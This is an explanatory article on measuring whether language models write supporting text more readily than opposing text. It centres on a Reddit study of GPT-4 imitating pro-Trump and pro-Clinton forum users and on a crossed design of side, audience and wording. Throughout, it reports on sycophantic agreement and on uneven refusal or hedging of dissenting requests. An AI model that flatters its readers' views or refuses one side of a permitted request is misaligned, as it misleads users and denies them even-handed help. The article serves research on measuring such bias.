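# Why AI-written political text may favour agreement over dissent, and how to measure the difference

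## What it means for a language model to favour agreement

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write political text for whichever side they are asked to represent. A model favours agreement when it supports its readers' view more readily, or more fully, than it opposes it. Suppose someone gives a model a discussion thread from r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and asks for the next reply as a forum member who backs Trump would write it. They then repeat the request, changing only "backs" to "opposes". If the first reply is a warm endorsement and the second is a refusal or a mild remark about press coverage, the model has favoured agreement with the forum's readers.

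Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, gave GPT-4 requests much like these and concluded that it creates consensus more easily than dissent. The meaning of that conclusion depends on what one contrasts with "consensus" and what one counts as "easily".

The *stance* of a text is its position (for, against or neutral) on a stated target. Stance differs from tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone and supportive in stance. *Supporting text* is text that a user requests in favour of a named target, and *opposing text* is text requested against it. These labels only make sense relative to that target, which can be a community's view, a proposition or a party. *Paired prompts* are two requests that differ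 only in which side the model should take.

Asking a model to take a specified side is called *stance-conditioned generation*. The user can either instruct the model directly, for example to argue against Trump, or give it a persona to imitate. Cirulli and colleagues used personas. They gave the model an invented earlier comment by the supposed author and told it to reply as that author would. This is a looser request than a direct instruction to dissent, because a real critic of Trump might well answer a thread with a joke or a question about turnout. A neutral reply is therefore less obviously a failure when the model is given a persona.

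### How a model comes to write either reply

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the stages of training a language model. The model starts by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and treats even an instruction as a passage to extend.

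Developers then train the base model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to carry out requests. This is usually followed by *preference tuning*, which trains the model toward responses that human raters prefer or that a model of their ratings scores highly. In the common version, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model to make it more likely to produce responses with high predicted scores.

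Once a model is trained, the prompt changes the odds of each next word it produces. The prompt includes everything in the context window, which is the stretch of text the model can process at once. In the forum example, that means the thread, the invented user history, the request and often a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The thread in a supporters' forum usually leans one way, so a request for dissent comes with a good deal of text expressing the opposite view.

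A tilt in the finished reply could come from any of these stages, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. One possible explanation is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm the views of the person or text it is answering. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use the word only for agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, because affirming a valid claim or a genuine preference is not a fault. The forum case is more complicated because a reply that sides with the pro-Trump thread goes against the user, who asked for dissent.

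A model may also have a *default stance*, the side it tends to take when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests for default stances by requesting text about an issue through a thousand writing templates and checking whether at least half of the responses take the same position. A default stance may still affect the text when the prompt assigns a side, so it could cause a difference between supporting and opposing text even with no audience involved.

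### Audience, political side and wording

People often merge three comparisons under the word "agreement".

Whether a text agrees or dissents depends on its audience. For example, Cirulli and colleagues invented a comment for their prompts that calls Trump "exactly the kind of leader we don't need". This comment is dissent in r/The_Donald but agreement in r/HillaryClinton, the corresponding forum for Hillary Clinton's supporters. The *agreement gap* is the difference in a stated outcome between text that agrees with its audience's prevailing view and text that dissents from it, with the political side held constant. Holding the side constant means comparing anti-Trump replies between the two forums, and separately comparing pro-Trump replies between them.

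The *side gap* is the difference in the same outcome between text for one political side and text for the other, regardless of audience. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies it by pairing counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and requesting both a positive and a negative text on each. The requests to criticise Obama and Reagan use the same words apart from the name, so a difference between the responses can't come from the instruction to criticise. It could still come from other differences between Obama and Reagan besides party.

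The *wording gap* is the difference between arguing for and arguing against a proposition as the prompt phrases it. It is easy to mistake for a political leaning because researchers tend to label the two kinds of text "pro" and "con". *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) uses propositions from Swedish voter guides, and "pro" means agreement with the proposition as written. Support for introducing a third legal gender and support for repealing the Gender Recognition Act therefore both count as "pro", though their political directions are opposite. Even a prompt meant as neutral can carry a direction. For example, one such prompt in the paper asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

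Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own labels in *Clash of Languages*. Their "pro" side is whichever side the prompt names, such as "environmental policies" for climate change and "security measures" for crime, so an average over topics like these can't be clearly read as left or right. A few of the phrases also name things that hardly anyone opposes, such as "medical services" and "democratic governance". If a model argued weakly against medical services, the cause might be the oddness of the request or a consensus in society, so the result would be weak evidence of a general reluctance to oppose.

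| Gap | What differs between the two texts | What a clean test keeps fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap | Whether the audience already holds the view | Political side | An anti-Trump reply in r/HillaryClinton and one in r/The_Donald |
| Side gap | Political side | Wording of the request, and the mix of audiences | A criticism of Obama and a criticism of Reagan |
| Wording gap | For or against, as the prompt phrases it | The policy the text defends | A text for keeping a law and a text against repealing it |

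A test in a single forum cannot separate the agreement gap from the side gap. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeing with the audience raises the share of replies that take the requested side by 10 percentage points, that writing for the Democratic side raises it by 4, and that the two effects add. In r/HillaryClinton, supporting text would lead opposing text by 14 points, because it both agrees with the audience and takes the Democratic side. In r/The_Donald, supporting text would lead by only 6, because the opposing text takes the Democratic side. The average of the two leads gives the 10-point effect of agreement, and half the difference between them gives the 4-point effect of side.

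Many requests name no audience. Someone who asks for one essay in favour of the euro and one against it can measure a wording gap. The same essays can also provide evidence about a side gap if there is outside information on where parties or their voters stand. Röttger and colleagues make this point when they distinguish bias on an issue from partisan bias. Such requests do not directly measure an agreement gap, because there is no prevailing view for the text to agree with.

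### Compliance, stance, strength and belief change

All three gaps are differences in "a stated outcome", and there are at least four outcomes one might state.

Compliance is whether the model attempts the task or refuses it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company has trained its models not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Such training could produce refusals on both sides of a pair or on only one. Bruinsma and colleagues use "compliance" differently, for the share of responses that argue in the requested direction, which this section treats as a separate outcome, described next.

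The next outcome is whether the text takes the requested side. A model can respond at length without doing so. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes responses that appeared helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the actual request. Röttger and colleagues sort responses into five stances, from "only pro" through "neutral/ambivalent" to "only con", with refusal as a separate label. The intermediate labels, "mostly pro" and "mostly con", cover *hedging*, which means adding qualifications and concessions that weaken the side the user asked for. An essay on the merits of capitalism that also mentions its risks would be labelled "mostly pro".

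Argument strength is how good a case the text makes through its reasons, evidence and handling of objections. It can be rated by human readers or by an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores other models' text. *Even-handedness* is a related measure of how far a model gives both requests in a pair help of similar depth and quality. Anthropic's example of a failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. Even-handedness is broader than argument strength because it also covers cases where a model refuses one request in a pair and fulfils the other.

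Equal treatment can also take more than one form. Phan and colleagues score the symmetry of a model's rhetoric separately from its helpfulness, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model treats both sides alike if it answers every political request with too many caveats to be helpful. A model can also be helpful every time by adopting whatever slant each prompt invites, but its rhetoric about the two sides may then differ a great deal.

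The last outcome is whether readers change their minds. Measuring this requires readers' opinions from before and after they read the text, or a comparison group that read something else. A study of "persuasion" may not measure it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour, and such an effort can fail. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures only whether a model attempts persuasion. Other methods score the text itself, or prompt a simulated reader, usually another language model, to state its beliefs at the end.

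A gap in one of these outcomes doesn't imply a gap in the next. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for each side, fulfils all the supporting ones and refuses 40 of the opposing ones. The gap in compliance is large, but the 60 opposing texts it did write may be as well argued as the supporting texts. They may even look better on average if the refused requests would have produced the worst texts. The measured difference in quality then depends on how the researcher treats the 40 refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues explain that scoring a refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding refusals describes it when it does the task. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, so refusals need to be reported separately.

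A model might fulfil every request and take the requested side every time, yet still favour agreement by giving reasons in its supporting replies and only insults in its opposing ones. Stance labels would be perfectly balanced despite this difference in argument strength. Strength is itself a weak guide to belief change, which also depends on the reader. Members of r/The_Donald have little room to move toward Trump, even after reading an excellent case for him. A mediocre case against him has far more room to shift their opinions, though they may also be quicker to dismiss it. The supporting text could therefore be rated stronger and still change fewer minds. Prior opinion may also affect the strength ratings, since readers may find an argument strong partly because they already accept its conclusion.

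"More convincing" can mean that a text argues better or that it changes readers' beliefs more, and whoever uses the phrase should say which. Refusal counts and stance labels can't support either claim. The conclusion that GPT-4 creates consensus more easily than dissent rests mainly on labels for which side each comment took, and these don't measure how convincing the dissenting comments were when the model did write them.

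## The Reddit experiment in which GPT-4 agreed more readily than it dissented

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo used Reddit conversations from around the time of the 2016 US presidential election. Their sample covers 387 users and 5,488 comments in r/The_Donald, and 100 users and 5,220 comments in r/HillaryClinton. Reddit discussions branch because people can reply to the original post or to any comment below it. The researchers removed the last comment of a branch and asked gpt-4-turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in late 2023, to write a replacement as the user who posted it.

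The model received the post and the comments leading up to the gap. The conditions differed in the user's history, meaning the examples given of what that user had supposedly written before. This history was either the user's real earlier comments, an invented comment praising the forum's candidate, or an invented comment attacking that candidate. A baseline condition included no history. Cirulli and colleagues ran each condition five times and averaged the results, since the model can write something different each time.

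GPT-4 then labelled the comments, including its own, as pro-candidate, neutral or anti-candidate. The candidate is always the one the forum supports, so anti-candidate comments are dissenting. GPT-4 also labelled each comment's sentiment and noted whether the comment contained violence.

### What GPT-4 wrote

More than half of the comments generated with a supporting history were pro-candidate, but fewer than 30% of those generated with an opposing history were anti-candidate. The same pattern appeared in both forums.

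Dissent almost disappeared when GPT-4 was given real histories, even though it had labelled 11.0% of those in r/HillaryClinton and 22.3% of those in r/The_Donald as anti-candidate. Pro-candidate histories made pro-candidate comments more likely than neutral histories did, but anti-candidate histories seldom led to anti-candidate comments. Most of the generated comments were positive or neutral in sentiment, and none received the violence label. Cirulli and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the real-history condition at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). They suggest that GPT-4 may seldom dissent because it was trained as a helpful assistant, or because a contrary opinion is harder to formulate. They also note that its comments leaned slightly toward the forum's candidate as prompts grew longer.

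GPT-4 agreed more readily than it dissented in both forums, which a preference for one political side can't explain on its own. If GPT-4 had simply preferred Clinton, it should have agreed easily in r/HillaryClinton and dissented easily in r/The_Donald.

The results have another possible explanation. In both forums, the agreeing history praises a politician and the dissenting history attacks one. A model that praises politicians more readily than it attacks them would produce the same results even if the forum members' views had no effect on its output. Using the anti-Trump history in r/HillaryClinton as well would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Cirulli and colleagues gave each forum only histories about its own candidate.

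The gap is also in stance rather than persuasiveness, since the experiment didn't measure readers' opinions. The researchers inspected comments by hand only to see whether they could tell real ones from generated ones, and they couldn't. The dissenting comments weren't obviously terser either, though sentence length is a poor guide to the quality of an argument. In r/The_Donald, sentences averaged 21.3 tokens with the opposing history and 17.0 with the supporting one, and in r/HillaryClinton the averages were 19.7 and 18.4.

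### How much dissent should the real histories have produced?

The 11.0% and 22.3% are the wrong figures to compare with the near-absence of dissent with real histories, which looks like the most striking result. They describe what users had written earlier, but the model's task was to write what a user would say next, and the comments that the researchers removed were mostly neutral.

The fair benchmark is the set of replies that the users being imitated actually wrote. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that r/The_Donald users with anti-candidate histories went on to criticise Trump in a quarter of their replies. Perfect imitation of those users would then produce anti-candidate comments equal to about 6% of the total, not 22.3%. A model that produced almost none would still fall short, but by far less.

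The neutrality of real replies also complicates the comparison between the two invented histories. If fewer than half of real replies were pro-candidate, a condition in which more than half are pro-candidate is more partisan than the forum. Some of the gap may come from too much support when the model imitates a supporter, as well as too little dissent when it imitates a critic. An outspoken supporter would presumably post more praise than the average member, so it's hard to say how much is too much. But it would be a mistake to assume that the model fails only in the opposing condition.

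### The invented histories

Each invented history consists of a single comment, together with the post it supposedly answers. The table summarises all four.

| Forum and history | What the invented user writes | The post it answers | Later events it seems to refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald, supporting | The country needs Trump back, because the economy was strong and the borders secure | A call for a leader who will bring people together | Trump's presidency |
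| r/The_Donald, opposing | Trump spent his time in office spreading lies and dividing the country | A call to move past anger and division | Trump's presidency |
| r/HillaryClinton, supporting | Clinton should have been president, because she has the experience and vision | A call for an experienced, intelligent and compassionate leader | Possibly Clinton's 2016 defeat |
| r/HillaryClinton, opposing | Clinton is dishonest and represents a corrupt establishment | The same call as in the supporting history | None |

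Both Trump histories discuss his record in office, but the threads date from 2016, before he took office. This mismatch might affect the opposing history more, because praise for putting America first fits easily into a 2016 thread, while a complaint about how Trump governed doesn't. GPT-4 may have written something neutral to avoid the contradiction. The anti-Clinton history doesn't have this problem, but GPT-4 tended not to dissent there either.

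The two Trump histories also answer different posts, so they are not a true pair. This could matter because models that simulate Reddit users are sensitive to the message being answered. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict users' stances in 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. They then rewrote only the last message from someone else before the user's reply. On a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (supportive), adding favourable arguments to that message moved the predicted stance by about 0.45 on average, while a plain paraphrase moved it by −0.04. The size of the effect may not carry over, because that experiment changed the live thread rather than an example in the user's history, and used predicted labels rather than written comments. The two Clinton histories do answer the same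 post, so this flaw can't explain the results in r/HillaryClinton either.

In all four histories, the invented users reply to posts that don't mention a candidate, so none of them is shown contradicting a supporter. The anti-Trump user even seems to agree with the post, a call for leaders who prioritise unity. The model can learn from these histories what a user believes about Trump or Clinton, but not that the user is willing to start an argument in a forum full of opponents, so a neutral reply is an even more reasonable guess.

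The experiment also used only one invented comment for each condition in each forum. Five runs over thousands of comments give a precise estimate of how GPT-4 responds to that invented comment, but little evidence of how it would respond to another. A different anti-Trump history, perhaps from someone who regularly argues with Trump supporters, might have raised the dissenting share well above 30%, or it might have made no difference.

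### Whether the labeller missed polite dissent

The only example of an anti-candidate comment in the labelling instructions was abusive, which may have led GPT-4 to associate opposition with abuse and to label milder criticism as neutral. Real users are sometimes abusive, but GPT-4's own comments never received the violence label, and any dissent it wrote was probably polite. Such mislabelling would therefore affect generated dissent more than real dissent, and it would not affect support.

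An error like this could produce most of the reported gap. For example, if GPT-4 wrote a comment for the requested side 55% of the time with either history, and the labeller recognised every supporting comment but only half of the dissenting ones, the measured shares would be 55% and 27.5%, which fits what Cirulli and colleagues found. These figures are invented, and the labeller may have been much more accurate. The sentiment labels are some evidence that the gap is real, since they also show few negative comments, but someone can disagree with a forum in a calm tone.

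Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) found errors of this kind in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, which compared Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum whose members are AI agents, with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. In threads that began with gossip, a language model labelled whether each reply challenged the opening judgement. By these labels, challenges made up 2.6 times as large a share of replies on PTT as on Moltbook. Two human annotators then checked 80 replies and found that the model had wrongly discarded some AI-written ones as off-topic. Correcting for the measured error rates lowered the ratio to between 1.0 and 2.4, depending on the method, and none of the corrected estimates could rule out equal rates. Without a similar check on comments from each of the four conditions, we can't tell how much of GPT-4's apparent lack of dissent is due to mislabelling.

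### Comparing each history with no history

Cirulli and colleagues reach their conclusion by comparing the two kinds of invented history. Over half of the comments took the supporting side when the history supported the candidate, and under 30% took the opposing side when it didn't. These percentages measure how often comments matched the history, but some of those comments would have taken the same side without it. For example, a model with no history, replying to a thread full of Trump supporters, will often write something favourable to Trump.

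The no-history condition makes it possible to measure how much each history changed the output. Let S be the share of pro-candidate comments with the supporting history and O the share of anti-candidate comments with the opposing history. Let S₀ and O₀ be the shares of pro-candidate and anti-candidate comments with no history. Then:

- The gap in levels is S − O.
- The gap in shifts is (S − S₀) − (O − O₀), which equals (S − O) − (S₀ − O₀).

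The gap in shifts is therefore the gap in levels minus the amount by which support exceeded dissent at baseline, when there was no history. If support and dissent were equally common at baseline, the two gaps are the same. If support was more common, the gap in shifts is smaller than the gap in levels, and it can reach zero or change sign.

The next table shows this with invented numbers. S is set at 55% and O at 28%, which are consistent with the reported results, and the baseline takes four possible values.

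| Invented baseline: pro-candidate / anti-candidate | Rise in support | Rise in dissent | Gap in shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 45 points | 18 points | 27 points |
| 20% / 5% | 35 points | 23 points | 12 points |
| 30% / 3% | 25 points | 25 points | 0 points |
| 40% / 2% | 15 points | 26 points | −11 points |

The gap in levels is 27 points in every row, but both histories have the same effect in the third row, and the opposing history has the larger effect in the fourth. Cirulli and colleagues say the generated comments generally side with the forum's candidate or stay neutral, and hardly ever oppose the candidate. That makes the first row the least plausible of the four.

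Even these shifts may understate the effect of the opposing history, because counting only anti-candidate comments misses cases where that history turns a would-be supporting comment into a neutral one. An alternative, much like the one Zhang and colleagues use, is to score pro-candidate comments as 1, neutral ones as 0 and anti-candidate ones as −1, then average them. The third row's baseline has an average score of 0.27. Suppose that the supporting history produces 55% pro-candidate and 1% anti-candidate comments, for an average of 0.54, and that the opposing history produces 5% and 28%, for an average of −0.23. The supporting history would then raise the average by 0.27, and the opposing history would lower it by 0.50. By this measure, the model would respond nearly twice as strongly to the opposing history, even though it would produce dissent about half as often as support.

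Something like this may have happened in r/The_Donald. In a supplementary analysis, Cirulli and colleagues averaged these scores for each user and compared generated users with real ones. In most conditions, the generated users' averages were slightly closer to the pro-candidate end. With the opposing history, however, they shifted toward the anti-candidate end, more so in r/The_Donald than in r/HillaryClinton. Cirulli and colleagues reply that their main conclusion concerns individual comments rather than users. But each user's average is calculated from the labels on individual comments, so an explanation has to account for both results. An obvious possibility is that the opposing history removed a good deal of support while adding a modest amount of open dissent.

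Another supplementary analysis suggests that GPT-4 did respond to the opposing history. Cirulli and colleagues converted the comments into embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's content and style) and averaged them for each user. They then trained a simple classifier to sort users into five groups: real users and those generated in each of the four conditions. It almost always recognised the real users, although manual inspection had failed to. Among users generated with the opposing history, it correctly identified 86% in r/The_Donald and 87.5% in r/HillaryClinton, compared with 82% and 75.5% for the supporting history. The opposing history clearly affected the text, but the classifier might have been detecting phrases borrowed from the invented comment, so this is weak evidence about stance.

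The shift from baseline isn't necessarily a better measure than the level, because subtracting the baseline can remove part of the effect we want to measure. The no-history prompt still contains a thread from a partisan forum, and if GPT-4 tends to agree with whatever thread it is shown, that tendency will appear in the baseline as a lead for support. In the third row, this tendency would account for the whole 27-point gap, with none of it due to a weaker response to requests for dissent. The level shows how often a model dissents when given a critic to imitate, while the shift shows whether it follows supporting personas more closely than opposing ones. "Creates consensus more easily than dissent" could describe either, but the comparison behind it supports only the claim about levels.

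A default lean toward support may be reasonable. Most people who take a side in r/The_Donald presumably favour Trump, so a pro-Trump comment is a sensible guess when the model knows nothing about the user. Comparing the model's comments with real replies in each forum would show how much of the lean is justified.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) shows that a simulator can come fairly close to real users' rate of pushback in one condition and still miss how that rate changes between conditions. Huang took conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something a person said, and had language models write the person's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main GPT-based simulator, gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both, so the chatbot's agreement or disagreement made no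 difference to how often it argued. Data on challenges alone would have hidden this and made the simulator seem only a little too argumentative. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as real users in both cases, but the difference between its two rates was much closer to theirs.

### Whether the result extends to other models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model, and there is good reason not to assume the result would hold. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same design change shifted a measure of polarisation by 76 percentage points in one leading model but by only 1 point in another. The evidence from similar experiments is mixed.

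The closest parallel is evidence against a general reluctance to take sides. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek models imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US election. DeepSeek took the Republican side in about 45% of its replies when told only that a user leaned Republican, and in 95% when instead given the user's biography and 30 of their earlier tweets. Imitations of users whom the researchers had classed as neutral were also more partisan than the users themselves. This is almost the reverse of GPT-4's behaviour with real histories on Reddit. But X has no equivalent of a forum where everyone supports the same candidate, and Nudo and colleagues grouped replies by the user's party, not by whether they agreed with the tweet being answered. Their results therefore show that models given real histories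 can write strongly partisan text, but not whether those models agree more readily than they dissent.

*Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task in r/science, a heavily moderated forum about research. Gemini 1.0 Pro, now a very old model, wrote comments that were angrier and less joyful than the real ones. This suggests that not every model that imitates Reddit users shares the pleasant tone of GPT-4's comments, though angry comments aren't necessarily dissenting ones, since people can be angry and still agree with each other.

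Most of the newer GPT and Claude models that Huang tested pushed back more often than real users did, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often. After challenges, the main GPT simulator pushed back 49% of the time when a language model judged the chatbot to be wrong and 21% when it judged the chatbot to be right. The rates for real users were closer together, at 24% and 19%. Many opinions in political threads can't be judged right or wrong in this way, so a model that argues mainly about facts might still rarely dissent in r/The_Donald.

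Personas can fail too. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes simulated debates over a constitution in which one agent was assigned to play an adversary. Two of the six model families couldn't sustain that role and agreed with the other agents from the start, so pressure from the debate wasn't the cause. The other four played the role successfully, which again suggests that the model matters a great deal.

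The strongest recent evidence for a tilt toward agreement comes from Hua and colleagues. The human check made their estimate for individual replies uncertain, but their comparison of whole threads held up. At least one reply challenged the opening judgement in 65.1% of human threads and only 21.3% of AI threads. Where an early reply agreed with the opening post, nobody later challenged it in 83.6% of AI threads, compared with 44.7% of human ones. The two forums differ in language, period and subject as well as authorship, and human gossip about romantic partners may invite more argument than an AI agent's review of another agent. The Moltbook agents were also free to choose their own side, whereas Cirulli and colleagues gave GPT-4 a critic to imitate, so the lack of challenges on Moltbook is better evidence of a default stance than of how well a model dissents when asked.

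## Designing a fair comparison between supporting and opposing text

The prompts in the Reddit experiment always combined dissent with attacks on politicians, so no later analysis could separate a reluctance to dissent from a reluctance to attack politicians. A fair comparison therefore depends mostly on decisions made before the model writes anything. The researcher needs to name the target, choose the outcome, write matched requests, test every combination of the factors, sample many wordings and settle the analysis plan, in that order.

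### Target, outcome and matched requests

The target should be the same in every community. "Trump" meets this requirement, but "the forum's candidate" doesn't, because it means Trump in one forum and Clinton in the other.

The researcher also needs to check what each audience thinks, because a forum's name is not reliable evidence of the views in a given thread. Most of the real comments that GPT-4 had to replace were neutral, so a thread in a supporters' forum may have no prevailing view to dissent from. One solution is to label the comments in each thread beforehand and keep only threads where most of the non-neutral comments take the same side.

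The next step is to choose a single main outcome. The example below uses the share of all requests that produce a text on the requested side, counting refusals as failures. The same design works if the outcome is argument strength or belief change.

The requests should be paired prompts that differ only in the factor being tested. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, apply this rule strictly to questions about international law. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a violation against another, and gave each one to the model twice, swapping the two countries' roles. Everything else stays the same, including the year (always in the future) and the invented place names, such as Eastville. The model has to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. If it calls the same act a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion"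 by the other, the facts of the scenario can't explain the difference.

Real names still carry associations, and a model may treat one country as a more plausible aggressor than another. Abboud and colleagues therefore added control pairs of fictional countries and of real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. They scored how uneven each pair of responses was, from 0 to 15. All seven models scored 0.50 to 2.11 points higher for countries in conflict or political tension than for the controls. But GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53 on the contested pairs and 3.75 on the controls, so most of its apparent bias was general inconsistency.

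A test of dissent could use a similar control, such as a forum for supporters of a fictional mayor. If the model also avoids dissent there, its associations with Trump or Clinton can't be the cause. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used a comparable control to test how models explain parties' positions to voters. They replaced the names of German and Dutch parties with labels such as "Party A", and the pattern of failures shifted with the labels.

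The supporting and opposing personas should have histories that are identical except for the verdict and written in reply to the same post. If one persona contradicts other people in its history, the other should too.

### Arguing each side in each community

Crossing two factors means running every combination of them. The factors here are the political side of the text and the community that reads it, which makes four cells. Let Y_LR be the outcome for left-wing text in a right-wing community, and name the other three cells in the same way, with the side first. Then:

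- Agreement gap = ½[(Y_LL + Y_RR) − (Y_LR + Y_RL)]
- Side gap = ½[(Y_LL + Y_LR) − (Y_RL + Y_RR)]

The agreement gap is the average of the two agreeing cells minus the average of the two dissenting cells. The side gap is the average for left-wing text minus the average for right-wing text. The next table shows the share of requests that produced a text on the requested side, using invented numbers.

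| | Left-wing community | Right-wing community |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing text | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Right-wing text | 0.24 | 0.54 |

The agreement gap is ½[(0.62 + 0.54) − (0.36 + 0.24)] = 0.28, and the side gap is ½[(0.62 + 0.36) − (0.24 + 0.54)] = 0.10. Someone who studied only the left-wing community would report a gap of 0.62 − 0.24 = 0.38. In the right-wing community alone, the gap would be 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18. As in the earlier two-forum example, 0.38 is the agreement gap plus the side gap, and 0.18 is the agreement gap minus it.

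Measuring agreement requires testing all four combinations of side and community, because whether a text agrees with its community depends on both (an interaction, in statistical terms). Peters and colleagues change one factor at a time from a baseline, which is a good way to isolate the effect of a party's name but isn't enough here. Suppose the baseline is left-wing text in a left-wing community, at 0.62. Changing only the side lowers the share to 0.24, and changing only the community lowers it to 0.36. These three numbers aren't enough to predict that changing both would bring the share back up to 0.54.

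The crossed design also helps when one side has better evidence. A model may reasonably write a stronger case for that side in both communities. If the advantage is the same size in both, it appears in the side gap and cancels out of the agreement gap.

Researchers should publish all four shares, because the gaps are averages. In this example, agreeing with the audience raises the share by 0.26 for left-wing text and by 0.30 for right-wing text. Increases of 0.56 and zero would produce the same agreement gap, but agreement would then raise the share for only one side. Running, in each community, a request that names no side adds only two cells and provides a baseline for calculating shifts as well as levels. The Reddit results showed that shifts and levels can lead to different conclusions.

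### Reversing the proposition

The comparison needs a third factor, which is the wording of the proposition. Suppose the proposition is "The gun-control law should be kept". Left-wing text argues for it and right-wing text argues against it. If the model does worse at arguing against whatever the prompt proposes, the right-wing text will be worse, and the difference will look like a political preference.

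To prevent this, half of the requests should use the opposite proposition, "The law should be repealed", so that left-wing text has to argue against the proposition. There are now eight cells, and the wording gap is the average of the four "for" cells minus the average of the four "against" cells. If the measured gap between the sides were 0.16 with the first proposition and 0.04 with the second, the side gap would be their average, 0.10, and the wording gap would be half their difference, 0.06. It's better to use a natural opposite like "repealed" than to insert "not", since a request to argue against not keeping a law is confusing.

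As long as both communities receive the same proposition, a constant wording gap cancels out of the agreement gap. Each text that argues "for" appears once before a friendly audience and once before a hostile one. The Reddit experiment lacked this protection. If we treat praise and attack as the "for" and "against" of a request about a politician, a full version would have had these eight cells:

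| Request | In r/The_Donald | In r/HillaryClinton |
|---|---|---|
| Praise Trump | Agrees (run) | Dissents (not run) |
| Attack Trump | Dissents (run) | Agrees (not run) |
| Praise Clinton | Dissents (not run) | Agrees (run) |
| Attack Clinton | Agrees (not run) | Dissents (run) |

We need the four missing cells to tell the explanations apart. If GPT-4 attacked Trump as rarely in r/HillaryClinton as in r/The_Donald, we should suspect that it avoids attacking politicians. If it attacked him often in r/HillaryClinton, the audience would be the better explanation.

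### Sampling wordings, topics and threads

One prompt per side isn't enough, because the wording of a prompt also affects the text it produces. Running the same prompt many times measures that effect more precisely but doesn't remove it.

Abboud and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting only the opening sentence of a prompt and keeping the countries in place. The depth of argument in the two responses, scored from 0 to 3, still differed by 0.94 on average. When contested countries swapped places, the difference was 1.18. Most of that difference therefore appears without any change of country, and someone who saw only the second figure could wrongly attribute it to the countries.

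Suppose a researcher writes five versions of a request and runs each in all four cells, often enough that random variation between runs is negligible. The five agreement gaps are 0.45, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.35, and their average is 0.28. A study that used only the first version would report 0.45, and one that used only the second would report 0.10, both with a tiny margin of error. Treating the five versions as a sample of possible wordings gives 0.28 with a 95% margin of about ±0.17. Twenty versions with the same spread would reduce the margin to about ±0.06, while more runs of the original five would hardly change it.

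The versions should vary as real requests do. Some users give a bare instruction, some describe a persona, and others paste in a draft and ask for an ending. Most studies need fewer than the thousand templates Röttger and colleagues used, and a few dozen is realistic. Every version should appear in every cell, so that an odd phrase can't affect only one side. The type of task should vary too. In *Poli-Bias*, three of the models were most uneven when classifying acts in law, while the two Qwen models were most uneven when defending the country under attack.

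Topics and threads cause a similar problem, because texts about the same topic or in the same thread tend to resemble each other. Suppose the model writes an agreeing and a dissenting reply to a thread, and does this m times per thread. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of different pairs from the same thread, where a pair's result is the outcome for the agreeing reply minus the outcome for the dissenting one. Then n pairs contain about as much information as this many independent pairs:

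- Effective number of pairs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With the invented shares above, 100 independent pairs in each community would give both gaps a 95% margin of about ±0.09, so the side gap of 0.10 would only just be distinguishable from zero. If the 100 pairs came from 10 threads and ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 53 independent pairs. The margin would grow to ±0.13, and the side gap could easily be zero. Even 2,000 pairs from those 10 threads would be equivalent to only about 96 independent pairs, slightly fewer than 100 threads would provide with one pair each. Money for generating text is therefore better spent on new threads than on repeated runs. A margin of ±0.05 would take roughly 345 independent pairs in each community.

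The analysis has to account for this grouping. A simple method is to calculate how far the agreeing replies lead the dissenting ones in each thread, then treat each thread as one observation. Averaging these leads within each community, as with the 0.38 and 0.18 above, gives both gaps.

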